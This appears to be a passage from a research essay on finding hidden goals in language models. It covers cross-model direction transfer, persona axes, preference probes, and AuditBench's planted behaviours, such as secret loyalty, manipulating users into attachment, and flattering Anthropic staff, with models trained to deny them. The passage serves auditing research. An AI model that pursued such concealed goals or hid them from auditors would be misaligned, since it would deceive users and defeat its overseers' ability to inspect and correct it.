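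They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model. The share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned fell from 39% to 23% for the medical copy, from 51% to 13% for the financial one and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers left the shares at 34%, 55% and 43%. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

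The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another, the outputs had 59% to 119% of the original effect on how strongly the target copy preferred fixed misaligned answers to aligned ones. But all three copies started with the same weights, so their heads and coordinates already matched. Subliminal learning also works best between similarly related models. Haseeb and Tahir say their result doesn't establish the same pattern in other architectures.

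### The same assistant character

Separately trained models seem to share one broad feature of character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each give 1,200 answers in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged each model's hidden states for each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the averages varied most.

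In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant character lay near the reviewer and consultant end. The researchers measured how closely each role matched this direction in each model, and the results correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities. Gemma's base model had a nearly identical direction, so it probably comes more from pretraining than from chat training.

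The models agreed less on finer differences between roles. For the second direction, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either one and Gemma. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's direction was almost unrelated to theirs. A hidden goal is likely to be one of these finer differences, because a model could pursue it while behaving like an ordinary assistant in most conversations.

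Lu and colleagues compared how the roles were arranged but didn't transfer a direction from one model to another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) used the effects of personas on one model's behaviour to predict their effects on another's, and also found only moderate agreement. After rescaling, the source model's effects typically accounted for 47% of the target's effects on new questions, compared with 62 to 79% for the target's own base model.

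### Similar preferences

Goals should also show up in what a model prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They summarised each model's choices by giving every outcome *x* an average value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The model's chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

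Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* and each has a σ² of 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. The largest ones preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Their values for the 500 outcomes were also more similar to each other. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train on overlapping data.

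Similar preferences don't imply shared directions, because two models can make the same choices with differently arranged hidden states. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could predict a model's values from its hidden states, and that this worked better in larger models, but they trained a separate probe for each model. If preferences are similar because the models share training data, we can also infer little from that similarity about an unusual goal that only one model acquired.

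Gilg and colleagues studied the direction behind such preferences more closely. They distinguished a description, such as "this ice cream is cold", from an evaluation, such as "this ice cream is good". Their probe predicted how strongly a model preferred new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen3.5 122B.

The probe seemed to track Gemma's evaluation of the text more than the text's content. In Gemma's default character, answers to harmful requests scored 4.5 points lower than answers to harmless ones. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, answers to harmful requests scored 1.2 points higher. This reversal did not occur with a probe that used another model's representation of the same text. Steering Gemma along the probe's direction changed the rate at which it chose a given task from about 1% to 99%, but the same method had no comparable effect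 in Qwen.

Researchers could also look for goals by transferring a direction for "good from this model's point of view", rather than one for gold, and checking which outcomes score high on it in the target model. This might reveal a goal that the source model lacks. However, Gilg and colleagues didn't transfer the direction between Gemma and Qwen, and their result for the sadistic model shows that training can make such a probe useless.

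### Searching for planted goals

Researchers can test methods for finding goals by planting a hidden goal in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with a model that secretly tried to exploit flaws in its reward. Three of the four teams that looked for the goal found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

*AuditBench* extends this to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different hidden behaviours. One version secretly favours Russia's interests, for example, and another tries to make users emotionally attached to it. The researchers trained some versions on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents describing it, then trained all of them not to admit it. They gave another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, various tools to find the behaviour and let it make ten guesses.

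The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that use hidden states helped less. They raised average success from 40% to 47% on versions that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On the other versions, they made little difference or lowered success.

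Steering the target toward honesty reduced the investigator's success rate to 22%, partly because the steered models often confessed to problems they didn't have. A direction taken from another model could mislead in the same way, by producing evidence of a goal that the target didn't have before steering.

Sheshadri and colleagues computed their steering vectors separately for each target and didn't try to transfer them. But they also planted the same 14 behaviours in Qwen3 14B using the same data, so much of the material for a transfer test already exists.

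### A test that would count

In a convincing test, researchers would plant the same goal in two models from different developers, A and B, and use a third model, C, that doesn't have it. They would also keep copies of A and B from before they planted the goal. Ideally they would write separate training data for A and B, so that shared wording couldn't explain a successful transfer.

The researchers would then look for a direction in model A by comparing situations where the goal changes the model's choices with similar ones where it doesn't. Both sets should mention the goal's subject equally often. If the goal is to promote gold, some texts should discuss gold when there is nobody to persuade, and others should give the model a chance to promote gold but not mention it. The researchers would fit maps from A to B and from A to C on texts of all these types.

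B would have to score higher than both C and its own earlier copy, because a high score alone would not show that B has the goal. C may detect a chance to promote gold without having the goal of promoting it, and the map may connect A's goal to that detection. Even if B did score higher, it might contain the information without using it, as Usama and Chang found for some of the information that models share.

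Removing the direction is a stronger test than adding it, because adding it could make any of the models promote gold. Suppose B promotes gold in 70% of suitable situations, and removing B's native direction lowers this to 25%. If removing the carried direction lowers it to 30%, the carried direction recovers (70 − 30)/(70 − 25), or 89%, of the native direction's effect. If removing a random direction lowers it only to 68%, that direction recovers about 4%. After the removal, B should still be able to answer factual questions about gold. If it can't, the researchers may have removed the concept along with the goal.

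The test situations also need to vary. If removal changes B's investment advice but not its spreadsheets or stories, the direction represents a narrow disposition. A failed transfer is informative only if the native direction works. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the 122 heads' access to the task description, the model could still carry out most steps, apparently by using other heads. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked access for 250. Removing one direction could likewise leave a goal intact.

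As a further control, researchers could transfer the direction for each of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* to models with each of the other behaviours. A direction for secret loyalty should reduce secret loyalty more than flattery or invented citations. If every direction weakened every behaviour, the cause would probably be general disruption or a common effect of the training. Many of the 14 are closer to dispositions than goals, though, so the most useful would be those that lead to different actions in different settings.

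A positive result would still apply only to goals planted through narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such goals may leave clearer traces than goals that develop gradually during ordinary training.

### When nobody knows what triggers the goal

In the proposed test, the researchers choose the goal and know which text activates it. In a real search they may not know this, and it is then hard to choose the right text for fitting a map. Armstrong and colleagues knew which prompts activate refusal, and Nyoma knew which prompts would produce lies because the prompts instructed the model to lie.

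Suppose a goal affects one prompt in 10,000. A random sample of 5,400 prompts, the number used for Armstrong and colleagues' basic map, has about a 42% chance of including at least one affected prompt. Sixteen harmful requests were enough for refusal, but collecting 16 prompts that the goal affects would take about 160,000 random prompts on average. Researchers also couldn't tell which of those prompts the goal affected.

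*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) recommends checking coverage before using a transferred monitor. Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score checks this for a direction already found in the source model. The score can't reveal a goal in the target model that none of the texts activated, because it doesn't use the target's hidden states.

One *AuditBench* behaviour has a narrow trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Tools that used hidden states didn't help the investigator find this. Another tool had the model write messages from imaginary users, many of whom claimed to work at Anthropic. With that tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, when both had the weaker training against confessing.

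Researchers could use the same method to collect text for a map, since a model's own writing may reveal the situations it was trained on. The method would work best when training left signs of those situations in the writing. The hardest *AuditBench* models had been trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, and no tool raised the investigator's success rate on them by more than about two percentage points.
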